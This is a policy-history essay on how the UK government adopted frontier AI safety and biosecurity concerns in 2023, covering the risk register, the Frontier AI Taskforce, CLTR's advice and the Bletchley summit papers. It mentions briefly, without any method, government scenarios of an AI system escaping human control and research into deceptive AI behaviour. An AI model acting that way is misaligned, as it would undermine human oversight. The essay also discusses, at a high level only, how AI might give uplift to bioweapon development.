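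Officials working on AI wrote of "AI biosecurity risks" about eleven weeks before the Cabinet Office published a biological strategy with only one vague warning about AI. The officials gave no example and did not say who had suggested the phrase, but the order of events suggests that the link between AI and biosecurity entered government policy through people working on AI.

Safety was one of the five principles in Donelan's March 2023 white paper, but in her foreword she warned mainly against a "heavy-handed and rigid approach". In February 2024, in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, she described the white paper as "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety", which makes the policy look more continuous than it was.

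### How the National Risk Register classed AI

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) came out on 3 August, after Sunak had changed course, but most of it reflects a classified assessment that officials had finished in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It describes 89 risks. Several are biological, including a pandemic, the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. None of the 89 is about AI, although Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in the foreword that technologies such as AI brought "a number of risks".

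AI was missing from the register's 89 risks because officials had begun to separate acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a single event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood. A chronic risk gradually wears down the economy, society or national security. The register covers acute risks. The government classed AI as a chronic risk and was setting up a separate process for those.

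Reporters drew opposite conclusions about AI from the government's 2023 risk register. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) listed AI among the dangers the government had removed. OODA Loop, a security news site, reported that Britain had officially classed AI as a security threat for the first time. The summary in Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023) is more exact, because it counts the 89 risks and mentions AI separately as a chronic risk. The government had recognised AI as a danger but had not yet assessed it the way it assessed pandemics.

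The label suits slow harms better than the catastrophe Sunak had begun to discuss, which might happen quickly. A biological attack planned with AI's help would be an acute event. But officials still assessed malicious risks over only two years, although they had extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards. That change followed a review that drew partly on the House of Lords inquiry to which Ord and CSER had given evidence.

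The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) responded by asking the government to include extreme risks in its work on chronic ones and to look 15 to 25 years ahead. James Ginns, its head of risk management policy, offered to help, "especially in AI and biosecurity", in a comment in Security World Market's *UK to raise security resilience with new National Risk Register*. Officials later acknowledged, in a UK government paper on resilience, that chronic risks such as AI can make acute ones worse. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 2025 then included a separate entry on AI.

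The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had spent two years trying to reform this system so that ministers would notice extreme risks, but Sunak turned to AI risk without waiting for those reforms.

### From the white paper to the Frontier AI Taskforce

| Date in 2023 | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Integrated Review Refresh | Ministers promise a task force to build British capability in foundation models |
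| 22 March | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit | Signatories ask laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 29 March | AI white paper | Existing regulators are to apply general principles, with no new law at first |
| 13 April | Ian Hogarth's essay in the *Financial Times* | Hogarth, a technology investor, warns against a race to "God-like AI" |
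| 24 April | Foundation Model Taskforce | The government announces an initial £100 million for it |
| 24 May | Meeting at Downing Street | Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discuss "existential threats" |
| 30 May | Statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit | Signatories, including the same three executives, rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority |
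| 7 June | Summit announcement | Sunak says Britain will host a summit on AI safety that autumn |
| 12 June | Biological Security Strategy | The government gives AI one warning, about "cyberbiosecurity" |
| 18 June | Taskforce leadership | The government names Hogarth as chair |
| 7 September | Change of name | The team becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce and reports on its work on the risks of the most capable models |

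The new position became public on 24 May. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Sunak and the three executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported this as the first time the Prime Minister had publicly acknowledged an existential threat from AI. The government's statement doesn't mention biology. Sunak also defended the white paper's approach and talked about better public services, so he was adding a concern about extreme risk to a policy still mostly about growth.

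*Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) gave a fuller account of the meeting, based partly on two unnamed people who knew what had happened. After a polite conversation about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about risks. He was worried that they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he asked them why. He then invited them to a summit in November, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release.

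The declaration that fits this description appeared six days after the meeting, so the account has at least one detail out of order. The organisers could have shown Sunak an early copy, the executives could have told him about it, or the two sources, speaking long afterwards, could have combined separate conversations. Their account of what was on Sunak's mind is also secondhand, so it deserves some caution. The invitation is easier to believe, since the public announcement came only two weeks later. If Sunak did issue the invitation on 24 May, he had settled on a summit within eight weeks of the white paper.

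### New models and public warnings

The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed the government. Ministers cited ChatGPT in March as a reason to act, and many of them could try it themselves. This explains why AI became urgent, but not why the government responded first by building more of the technology and then by discussing whether it might end humanity.

GPT-4 may explain part of the difference, since it came out a day after the Integrated Review Refresh and officials can't have had long to absorb it before the white paper. The public warnings probably explain more. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said in September that arguments about superintelligence had been "very much on the fringes of credible discussion" until about six months earlier. Aitken thought the new focus was a dangerous distraction from present harms, so she had no reason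 to exaggerate the influence of the people behind it.

The pause letter and Hogarth's essay came early enough to have influenced Sunak before the meeting of 24 May. The extinction statement came too late to cause the meeting, but it added to the press coverage, and Sunak responded that he was looking at the matter "very carefully".

These warnings didn't depend on biosecurity advisers. The risks raised in the pause letter were propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over machines, and Hogarth's main fear was a system far more capable than people. The extinction statement mentioned pandemics, but only as a comparison to show how serious the danger from AI could be. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had been Chancellor during Covid-19 and didn't need a specialist to explain that comparison.

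### The company leaders

Sunak had unusually direct contact with the AI companies. On 24 May he met three of their executives at Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that he met the head of Google's parent company two days later, though their conversation was largely about growth and Britain's ambitions in technology. The three executives from the first meeting would soon say publicly that their own products might contribute to human extinction, a claim that carries weight with a minister because it seems to go against the speaker's interest.

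Critics answer that talk of frontier risk served the companies' interests. Aitken argued that talk of future "frontier" models was a way to justify including the largest firms in discussions, because they were building such models. Each view could be right about some executives, but neither can be tested against a record of what Sunak found persuasive.

According to Perrigo, Sunak raised the risks himself, which his guests from the companies had not expected. This makes it less likely that the companies planted the concern, though their public position still mattered because Sunak asked them about it.

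Other governments had the same access to company leaders. The White House's list of attendees at its 4 May meeting on responsible AI includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and President Biden's national security adviser. Access therefore can't explain why Britain in particular called a summit, though it may explain why the companies agreed so quickly to attend. Company leaders could warn a prime minister about extreme risk without help from British experts on disease, and nothing in the joint statement suggests they had such help.

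### Hogarth, Clifford and the Taskforce

Hogarth's influence looks easier to trace than any other adviser's, because the Taskforce changed so much while he led it. In March ministers wanted it to build British AI capability. By September it had recruited AI safety researchers, and its new partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a group that tests whether advanced models could cause catastrophes. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and several national security figures had joined as advisers.

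But the Taskforce had a safety role before Hogarth became its chair in June. Under the joint statement of 24 May, the companies would help it use AI to improve public services, and it would "advance approaches to AI safety". Hogarth's April essay may have helped to persuade the people who gave it that role. Sunak could also have chosen him because the policy had already moved towards his views.

Hogarth clearly shifted the emphasis toward safety. In May the government had presented the £100 million mainly as support for better public services, but he described it as the largest sum any state had ever committed to AI safety. In September a government spokesperson still said that the Taskforce would work on benefits as well as risks.

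Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, also chaired the government's research agency ARIA and advised the Taskforce. In June 2023, at a London conference for effective altruists, he encouraged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or take secondments there. He said most people in policy did not know the arguments about risk his audience took for granted, and warned that talk of apocalypse rarely persuaded policymakers.

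His remark is useful evidence because he made it only weeks after the change and knew the officials involved. It suggests that the new policy had started with a few people around Sunak and that most of Whitehall had yet to catch up.

Hogarth is also the only figure here who was clearly concerned about biological risk. He told the *Financial Times* that he worried about AI systems designing new viruses, and about cyber-attacks. He had followed AI research for years as an investor and as co-author of an annual report on it, so he could have learned of the danger from many people besides CLTR. Clifford had a more direct link to biosecurity specialists through the podcast he recorded in 2021 with CLTR's founders and Gregory Lewis, but this doesn't show that they influenced him.

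### A global role for Britain

Sunak also had political reasons to lead on AI. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023), who worked at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, suggested that with perhaps less than a year left in office, Sunak may have seen AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. That would explain why he hurried to hold an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules. Gill added that Sunak should be "taken at his word" about AI's importance, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

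The government wanted Britain to lead the international conversation on AI before it became concerned about extinction. In the March white paper, ministers wanted to do this by showing that the country's light regulation worked. At the May meeting, Sunak said that Britain was well placed to lead a discussion of the necessary "guardrails". He still wanted Britain to lead, but now on safety rather than on regulation that helped business.

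Safety was the better subject for a summit because no government had yet taken the lead on the most extreme risks, while the European Union was well ahead on legislation and the United States had most of the leading companies. Britain also had Google DeepMind in London and several university groups that studied these risks. This reasoning fits Sunak's choices, but the government never set it out in these terms, and nobody has produced a document in which an adviser did.

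The government's turn to frontier AI risk can be explained without biosecurity experts, but their main subject, pandemics, may have made the focus on AI risk easier to defend. Gill cited Covid-19 as the reason governments should take unlikely disasters seriously, and according to Perrigo, the Taskforce was modelled on the unit that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. CLTR had been making Gill's argument since 2021, but by 2023 it was widespread.

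### Years of preparation

According to the last explanation, the organisations that had studied existential risk for years deserve most of the credit. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, GovAI's history of British AI regulation, dates concern about catastrophic AI risk in Britain to around 2012, when firms such as DeepMind began to make impressive progress. But regulators were then mainly discussing bias and discrimination, and by 2022 the government had chosen a light approach to regulation. So a decade of concern had produced little policy on extreme risk apart from the passage in the 2021 AI strategy.

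These organisations had supplied ideas that officials used. The government's white paper cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report to which several CSER researchers contributed, and a paper by Jess Whittlestone, later of CLTR, and Jack Clark on why governments should monitor AI development. The advisers had no such public proof that officials had used their work in the Biological Security Strategy. But the same white paper promised to tolerate some risk, so the citations don't explain what changed afterwards.

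The organisations also supplied people to government. Nitarshan Rajkumar had been advising DSIT on AI policy since April. His doctoral supervisor, David Krueger, worked on the risk of extinction from AI and later joined the Taskforce as a researcher. Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at CSER, said there had "definitely been a push" to place people from existential risk bodies in policymaking jobs. CLTR gave its own briefings to No 10 in the summer, after the summit was announced. The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy.

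Haydn Belfield of CSER, who had written a chapter of *Future Proof* and calls himself an effective altruist, said in September 2023 that groups like his had petitioned the government for years about pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Ministers now seemed more willing to listen, but he was "not sure we've gotten any better at it" and thought instead that "the world's gotten worse".

The timing supports Belfield, though he had some reason to play down his colleagues' power because journalists were then asking whether a small movement had captured government policy. CLTR and CSER made much the same case in 2021 and 2022 as in early 2023, so their advice alone can't explain the government's sudden change. By May, however, anyone could use ChatGPT, and the leaders of the companies behind such systems had begun to repeat the advisers' warnings.

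Earlier work on extreme risks may still have shaped the government's response. Once Sunak wanted to act, he could find people in London, Oxford and Cambridge who had already written about testing models, monitoring computing power and assigning responsibility for unlikely disasters. Without them, the government would probably have taken longer to staff a safety team and might have held a more general summit.

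Most of the preparation that mattered in the spring was about AI itself, including the two works cited in the white paper and Rajkumar's job. The white paper also mentioned "AI biosecurity risks", though it is unclear where that concern came from, and Sophie Rose of CLTR had given a warning earlier in the year. Neither Rose nor the white paper claimed that this danger had prompted the Prime Minister to act.

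## What did the advisers do between June and the November summit?

In the five months before the Bletchley summit, the AI specialists among the advisers helped write a plan for regulating frontier AI that reached No 10. They also advised teams in the science department (DSIT) and contributed to a government guide for AI companies. The biosecurity specialists left a much shorter record on AI, nearly all of it from mid-October onwards. Official documents confirm little of this, so the comparison depends largely on what CLTR chose to publish and on one press report.

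### The contacts in order

In September 2023, Laurie Clarke of Politico reported on the briefing at No 10 and on the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's (CLTR) informal advice to DSIT. TIME profiled Jess Whittlestone on 7 September and described her as spending much of her time advising officials. The UK Government's register of ministers' meetings lists a roundtable that CLTR attended. CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, posted on 14 November, describes the summit week, the guide and a secondment to DSIT.

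The advisers also wrote for officials. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* set out the plan (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). In August, CLTR and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published a briefing paper that offered the government a framework for dealing with AI risk (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023).

| Date in 2023 | Event | Who took part | CLTR team | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
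| July | Plan for regulating frontier AI | Whittlestone and 23 co-authors | AI | Anderljung and colleagues |
| August | Briefing paper on AI risk | Whittlestone and four co-authors | AI | Janjeva and colleagues |
| 29 August | Roundtable on AI with Michelle Donelan, the science secretary | CLTR, GovAI and six other bodies | Not stated | UK Government |
| By September | Presentation of the July paper at No 10 | The Prime Minister's advisers and DSIT officials | AI | Politico |
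| By September | Informal advice | Teams in DSIT | AI | Politico |
| 18 October | Report on AI and biological weapons | Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose | Biosecurity | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| By 27 October | Contribution to the guide for AI companies | CLTR staff, unnamed | Probably AI | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Week of the summit | Panel at the AI Fringe | Nelson | Biosecurity | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
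| About the same week | Workshop held by DSIT and the Royal Society | Nelson and Rose | Biosecurity | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| 1 November | First day of the summit | Whittlestone | AI | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| By 14 November | Secondment to DSIT, one day a week | Whittlestone | AI | Politico and Centre for Long-Term Resilience |

The No 10 presentation has no exact date, but it must have come before Clarke's article and, unless officials saw a draft, after the paper came out in July. By then Sunak had already announced the summit, so the presentation could have influenced what the summit discussed but not the decision to hold it.

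### What the July paper proposed

Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Whittlestone and Jade Leung, three of the paper's six lead authors, had also contributed the AI chapter of *Future Proof* in 2021. By 2023 Leung worked at OpenAI. Of the other three lead authors, one also worked there and one worked at Google DeepMind, so half of the six worked for companies that the plan would regulate. Not every contributor agreed with every claim, and none spoke for an employer. Whittlestone edited the paper and helped to set its direction and convene the group.

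Anderljung and colleagues began with three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, because nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do, and users keep finding new abilities after its release. People can find ways around the safeguards on a released model. Models also spread, because others can copy, steal or rebuild them. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave researchers who applied access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

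Most existing and proposed rules covered particular uses of AI, such as policing. The group argued that such rules would miss some of the most severe dangers, and that regulation should begin while a company was still developing a model. This conflicted with British policy, as the March white paper had left AI to existing regulators in each sector. But the group wrote mainly with the United States in mind and hoped that other countries could adapt the ideas.

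They proposed three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Companies, researchers, ethicists and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, which could later become law.
- **Registration and reporting.** Developers would tell regulators what they were building. Governments could also order audits and protect whistleblowers.
- **Compliance.** Voluntary certification would come first. A supervisory authority could then fine companies or shut them out of the market, and a state could require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one.

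Licensing was the most controversial idea, and the group limited it to the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the AI systems of 2023 could be too burdensome for the risk involved. They also warned that hasty rules could be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become difficult to change, strengthen the largest firms and slow safety research.

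Biosecurity provided one precedent for licensing at the development stage. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. The rules apply to possession, so doing only research does not exempt a laboratory.

The group also drafted initial standards. Developers would test a model for dangerous abilities and for whether it reliably did what people intended, and outside experts would check the results. The level of risk would determine how widely developers could release the model, and they would repeat the assessment as new information came in. A model would count as dangerous only if it made harm significantly easier than other sources already did. The same comparison underlies the idea of "uplift", the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from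 an AI system.

Biology illustrates all four of the paper's risk levels:

| Level of risk | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limit who can obtain the model itself, and watch for new evidence |
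| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it only with strong safeguards |
| Severe risk | An assistant that can design new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic like Covid-19 and order their manufacture | Do not release it, and consider deleting it |

The paper presented at No 10 included a biological catastrophe among its examples, and the group's list of possible dangerous abilities began with helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons. Both cases were hypothetical. The group wrote that models then in use did not appear to have abilities that dangerous, and the two experiments it cited for the weapons example mostly concerned chemistry.

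Nelson and Rose are not among the 24 authors or the people thanked, and none of the authors listed a biosecurity organisation as an affiliation. AI policy specialists could therefore raise the biological danger with No 10 without CLTR's biosecurity team, though they may have discussed it with their colleagues.

The plan also left out two of that team's main subjects. The group's definition of frontier AI excluded models built only for a narrow purpose, such as making a pathogen more virulent, because the group thought more targeted laws would suit such models better. The group supported screening DNA orders but did not discuss how to do it. Nelson and Rose published a report on DNA screening in November 2023, and CLTR followed it with one on AI-enabled biological tools in March 2024.

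### What the government took up

The government began using the term "frontier AI" that summer and put it in the Taskforce's new name in September. The timing is consistent with officials taking the term from the July paper, but they could equally have heard it from the companies, whose staff helped to write the paper.

Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model by the severe harm it might do, whereas the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the guide to which CLTR contributed, used the government's own definition, which compares a model with the most advanced of the day. That is close to the practical test Anderljung's group had suggested for finding frontier models, which was to look for models that advanced the state of the art, perhaps by setting a very high threshold for computing power. The official definition is easier to apply but doesn't explain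 why a model might be dangerous. CLTR later reported some confusion about the definition at the AI Fringe.

The guide came out on 27 October, five days before the summit, and covers nine practices. On the same day, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the companies published their own policies, which Donelan had requested in September. Readers could compare these policies with the guide.

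Most of the standards proposed in July reappear in the guide. It describes testing for dangerous abilities and controllability, giving independent evaluators access before release, and testing again afterwards. Companies could also set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause development if they reached one without the agreed safeguards.

Before training a model, a company could tell the authorities what the model was for, what data and computing power it would need, and why the training was safe enough. It could then report significant changes during training, and any safety incidents or near misses.

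The UK Government did not make the policies compulsory. Ministers were "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and thought the companies were best placed to decide which ones applied to them. The July group had called self-regulation an important first step that would probably not be enough. The government adopted self-regulation but did not commit to a supervisory authority or licences.

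Whittlestone told TIME in September that the summit should move towards "meaningful accountability" and stop relying on "pinky promises from companies". After the summit, CLTR welcomed the companies' agreement to give governments early access to models for testing, and the plans for AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It still wanted governments to tell companies what safe development required.

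### How much of the guide came from CLTR?

CLTR said it had "contributed to and reviewed some parts" of the guide, especially those on reporting and on how companies govern risk. In the introduction, the government credited research institutes, academics, companies and civil society as groups and said it had worked with them throughout. This is consistent with CLTR's account, but CLTR is the only source for its specific involvement.

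The risk governance passages resemble CLTR's earlier work. They describe how companies could make named individuals accountable for key decisions, separate roles within risk management and let outsiders verify the results. CLTR had been urging the government since 2021 to adopt a similar division of duties, known as the "three lines of defence". But that model came from business, so another contributor could easily have suggested it.

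Other parts had clearer origins elsewhere. Many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine practices in July. Several firms had also begun to use "responsible capability scaling", which ties stricter safeguards to more capable models. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers on nine safety areas that the company sent in a letter dated 5 October, so the headings were in place by then. If CLTR contributed after that date, it was adding detail under existing headings.

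Similar wording is a poor guide to who influenced whom. CLTR wrote in November that government expertise would stop companies from being able to "mark their own homework", but the UK Government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) progress report had used almost the same phrase in September. The expression is common in Britain, but if either borrowed it from the other, CLTR borrowed it from the Taskforce.

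Even so, the guide is the best evidence that officials used CLTR's advice on AI before the summit. CLTR named the guide and the subjects it had worked on, and those subjects appear in the published text. One would need the drafts to know how much difference the advice made.

### Whittlestone's secondment and the summit

Whittlestone worked at DSIT one day a week on secondment. Clarke's article dated the secondment to the run-up to the summit. In a post on 14 November, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wrote that she "has taken on" the role and listed it with its plans for the coming months.

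The two accounts can both be right. CLTR gave no start date, and its wording fits a posting that had begun earlier and was going to continue. If the posting began in November, an article from September could have mentioned it only as a plan. So Whittlestone and DSIT had most likely agreed on the secondment by September, and it continued after the summit. The exact start date is unknown. She may not have started by early September, since TIME described her advice to officials at length without mentioning a secondment, but a short profile could easily omit it.

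According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), her subject was the government's "ongoing approach to regulation", which is broader than the summit. CLTR announced the arrangement publicly, so its existence is well established, and critics objected to it. It is strong evidence of access, though neither account connects it with a particular decision. In spring 2024, CLTR was still advising several DSIT teams on frontier AI and was finishing a paper for the department on how AI developers should govern risk.

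In the TIME interview, Whittlestone said she almost worried that the focus on extreme risks had "gone too far", and that inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power were getting too little attention in British policy. She had encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts around the summit.

She attended the summit's first day, 1 November, but CLTR did not say which discussions she joined. The UK Government (2023) published the chairs' summaries of that day's roundtables, and one of them includes the July paper's point that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous. The summary also mentions the benefits of open models and the need for more discussion. CLTR called the subject contentious and thought people were moving away from a simple choice between open and closed models.

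### The biosecurity team

Nelson spoke about the risks of AI-enabled biotechnology on a panel at the AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere that brought a wider range of people into the debate during the week of the summit. The panel was separate from the government's meetings at Bletchley. Her place on it shows that the organisers regarded her as an expert, but not that ministers or officials heard her.

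The workshop is more significant, because DSIT held it jointly with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. CLTR mentioned in one sentence that Nelson and Rose took part, but did not give the subject, the date or the other participants. It is the only meeting in CLTR's account between its biosecurity specialists and the department responsible for AI. If it took place in the week of the summit, as CLTR implies, it came after the government had published its guide and too late to change much of the agenda.

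Nelson and Rose had better access to government on biosecurity, their own subject, through the Cabinet Office's work on the Biological Security Strategy. CLTR's two teams therefore dealt mainly with different departments, and the team that knew DSIT was better placed once frontier AI became urgent.

### What the official records confirm

The best official evidence of CLTR's access is the UK Government's register entry for 29 August, which lists it as a guest at Donelan's "Roundtable on AI". The other guests were GovAI, the British Computing Society, the Yale Digital Ethics Centre, Demos, the Alan Turing Institute, the Trade Union Congress and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The register lists only organisations, not individuals. Given the subject and the other guests, CLTR probably sent someone from its AI team, but Nelson or Rose could have attended.

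CLTR was one of eight bodies at that meeting, several of which focused mainly on how AI affects workers and society. Anthropic met Donelan the same day and DeepMind had met her five days earlier, each listed separately. This suggests that the companies got more of the minister's attention than the think tanks did.

The register cannot confirm or refute Clarke's account of No 10 because it covers only ministers' meetings, and the people she described were advisers and officials. The evidence for the presentation is still her reporting, although the roundtable and the secondment make it easy to believe that CLTR had such access.

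The Taskforce's documents show that the government wanted biological expertise for its work on AI. In its September report, the Taskforce warned that a system better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. By 30 October, Hogarth (2023) counted 11 partner organisations working across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI. CLTR praised the Taskforce in its account of the summit but did not claim to have worked on its biological research. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September, according to the UK Government's paper on frontier AI, so officials could get advice from many people outside CLTR.

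This evidence suggests that CLTR's AI specialists had the closer contact with No 10 and DSIT before the summit. But the public record probably makes the gap between the two teams look larger than it was. Advice about how somebody might use AI to build a biological weapon is less safe to publish than advice about how companies should report to government, so it is more likely to stay private.

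## How did biological weapons enter the government's case for the summit?

Officials brought biology into the public case for the Bletchley summit in September 2023, three months after Rishi Sunak had announced the event, as an example of how somebody might misuse frontier AI. The government's statement on his meeting with the heads of three AI companies in May had not mentioned biology. Officials usually paired it with cyber-attacks, which their own analysts considered the more pressing threat. On 26 October, six days before the summit, Sunak listed the dangers of AI in a speech and began with chemical and biological weapons. On biology, the main government paper drew heavily on an American non-profit and a researcher at Oxford, and did not cite CLTR.

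### The summit's stated scope

The phrase "AI biosecurity risks" appeared in the March white paper without an example. Ministers gave one on 4 September, when they published their aims for the summit. They said the event would deal with risks that the most powerful AI systems created or made much worse, and their only example was "the proliferation of access to information which could undermine biosecurity". They did not mention cyber-attacks, disinformation or loss of control in the announcement.

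It is unclear who suggested the example, which had several possible sources. The government said it had already consulted outside groups, and Donelan's roundtable, where CLTR was one of eight guests, had taken place the week before. The July paper that CLTR presented at No 10 had raised a similar danger, but AI company staff had helped write it, and the Taskforce was forming its own view.

The Taskforce's September report and Hogarth's remarks to the *Financial Times* concerned AI systems that model biology better or design new viruses, rather than chatbots that pass on existing knowledge. The two technologies would help different people, but in public officials used the word "biosecurity" for both.

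On 25 September ministers set the summit's scope in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants and the public. They chose two categories of risk: loss of control over advanced systems, and misuse, which included AI helping a bad actor "in biological or cyber-attacks", in developing dangerous technologies or in interfering with critical systems. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation, which were among the harms that worried critics of the "frontier" agenda, to international bodies and domestic policy that already dealt with them.

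The introduction also covered narrow AI systems, which are built for one kind of task, if they had dangerous abilities. A specialised biological model could qualify, but the summit was mainly about general-purpose models.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, a June paper by the Oxford researcher Sandbrink (2023), had already separated two dangers that officials were treating as one. Sandbrink argued that large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, would mainly increase the number of people able to misuse biology. He argued that the main effect of biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents, would be to increase the harm that the most capable people could do.

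Sandbrink's argument about language models starts from past weapons programmes. Several failed despite having trained staff and suitable equipment, apparently because they lacked a particular piece of knowledge or practical skill. A search engine can find the same sources as a chatbot, but a chatbot can also combine them and fit the answer to what the user already knows. Sandbrink thought later systems might also help with tacit knowledge, the skill scientists acquire through practice and rarely write down. He left open whether written instructions could provide that help to somebody with little laboratory experience.

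He also said that if AI could one day direct laboratory robots, a small group might do work that has so far needed a large team, which is hard to run in secret. He added that chatbots could make biological weapons seem easier to obtain than they are, which would encourage more people to try. He cited al-Qaeda, which he said began serious work on one biological agent only after American officials had spoken publicly about the risk of bioterrorism. The example suggests that ministers who warn the public about AI and biological weapons could also encourage attempts.

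Sandbrink expected design tools, by contrast, to matter most to states and other sophisticated groups, because using them well took expertise. In 2023 the tools could produce only proteins with fairly simple functions, but in time they might allow such groups to create pathogens much worse than any known today. In the worst case, language models would make powerful design tools usable by people who could not have operated them alone.

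The distinction matters for policy because different people make each kind of tool. A few large companies build the leading language models, so a government can ask them to control access and let outsiders test each model before release, which Sandbrink considered urgent. Many academic groups and companies build design tools and usually publish them openly. Sandbrink thought the risks from these tools were less well defined, and recommended that developers and policymakers monitor them, with better screening of DNA orders as a safeguard. He also saw more reason to worry about biology than chemistry, because a poison does not spread from person to person.

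The summit's focus on general-purpose models from a few companies fits Sandbrink's advice on language models well, but fits his concern about design tools less well, because most makers of those tools were not among the companies Sunak was inviting.

### Where in the process AI might matter

On 18 October CLTR's biosecurity team published its own report. Nelson and Rose explained in *Report launch* that they had divided the development of a biological weapon into steps, from the first malicious intention to a deliberate release, and asked how AI tools might affect each one. They focused particularly on specialised life-science tools.

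Analysing an attack step by step makes it easier to examine the general fear that AI could help attackers. If most would-be attackers fail at a step where AI offers no help, better advice on the other steps would change little. But if AI makes the hardest step easier, the overall danger could rise sharply, and a government would know where to put a safeguard. Nelson and Rose wanted to use the analysis to find points where somebody could intervene and to compare possible measures.

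They also sorted AI-enabled biological tools by what the tools can do, how mature those abilities are, and which uses carry a high risk of misuse. An alarming ability that barely works should be monitored, but a mature one may need rules now. They wanted rules to target particular abilities so as not to hold back the rest of biology, and warned that people could overstate the threat from AI as well as overlook it.

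Sandbrink had compared two broad classes of technology, while Nelson and Rose offered a way to examine individual tools and steps. But their report came out more than three weeks after ministers fixed the summit's scope and only a week before the government published its main papers. Officials could have seen a draft, though neither CLTR nor the government has said so.

### What the October papers said

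The government published a discussion paper and two annexes, all dated 25 October. It described the discussion paper as material for the summit, not official policy.

The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, lists three kinds of misuse: "Dual Use Science risks", which cover biological and chemical weapons, then cyber-attacks and disinformation. Although dual-use science comes first, the passage on cyber-attacks is nearly twice as long, and the one on loss of control is more than twice as long.

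Officials were also careful in their claims about biology. They wrote that frontier models could give users tailored scientific knowledge and some help with planning laboratory work, and might make specialised biological tools easier to use. But they described the effect of current systems on biological and chemical security as "still limited", because significant barriers to laboratory work remained, and noted that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. Studies had not yet compared the models with web searches, so it was unclear whether the models gave users any additional help.

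The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the first annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It described five scenarios for 2030. In one, open-source developers have released highly autonomous AI agents with few safeguards, and the intelligence services find signs that terrorists are using them to try to make biological weapons. The other four concern unemployment, widespread crime and deception, a system that may escape human control, and disappointing progress. The office called all five plausible but said they were not predictions. It also described three ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, none involving biology: a misaligned system, dependence on one company's model, and gradual overreliance on AI.

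The second annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is the most useful for judging priorities because it draws on intelligence assessments and ranks the dangers. It ranks digital risks, such as cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, as the most likely to appear by 2025 and the greatest in impact, and says political manipulation could become as serious. "Weapon instruction", which covers chemical and radiological weapons as well as biological ones, comes last in its list of six significant risks.

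The assessors thought generative AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about such weapons, and that the companies' safeguards varied in quality. Attackers would still need materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, although those barriers had been falling. The need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" (a probability of at least 95 per cent on the assessors' scale) continue to impede sophisticated physical attacks up to 2025. They saw a realistic possibility that AI would speed up biotechnology, but expected any resulting increase in risk to come mostly after 2025.

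### Sunak's speech

The next day Sunak presented these papers at the Royal Society. He said they included an assessment by the intelligence services and gave "a stark warning". Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began his list of dangers by saying that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". He then listed terrorism, cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse and, finally, the possibility that humanity might lose control of AI, which he called the most unlikely but most extreme case.

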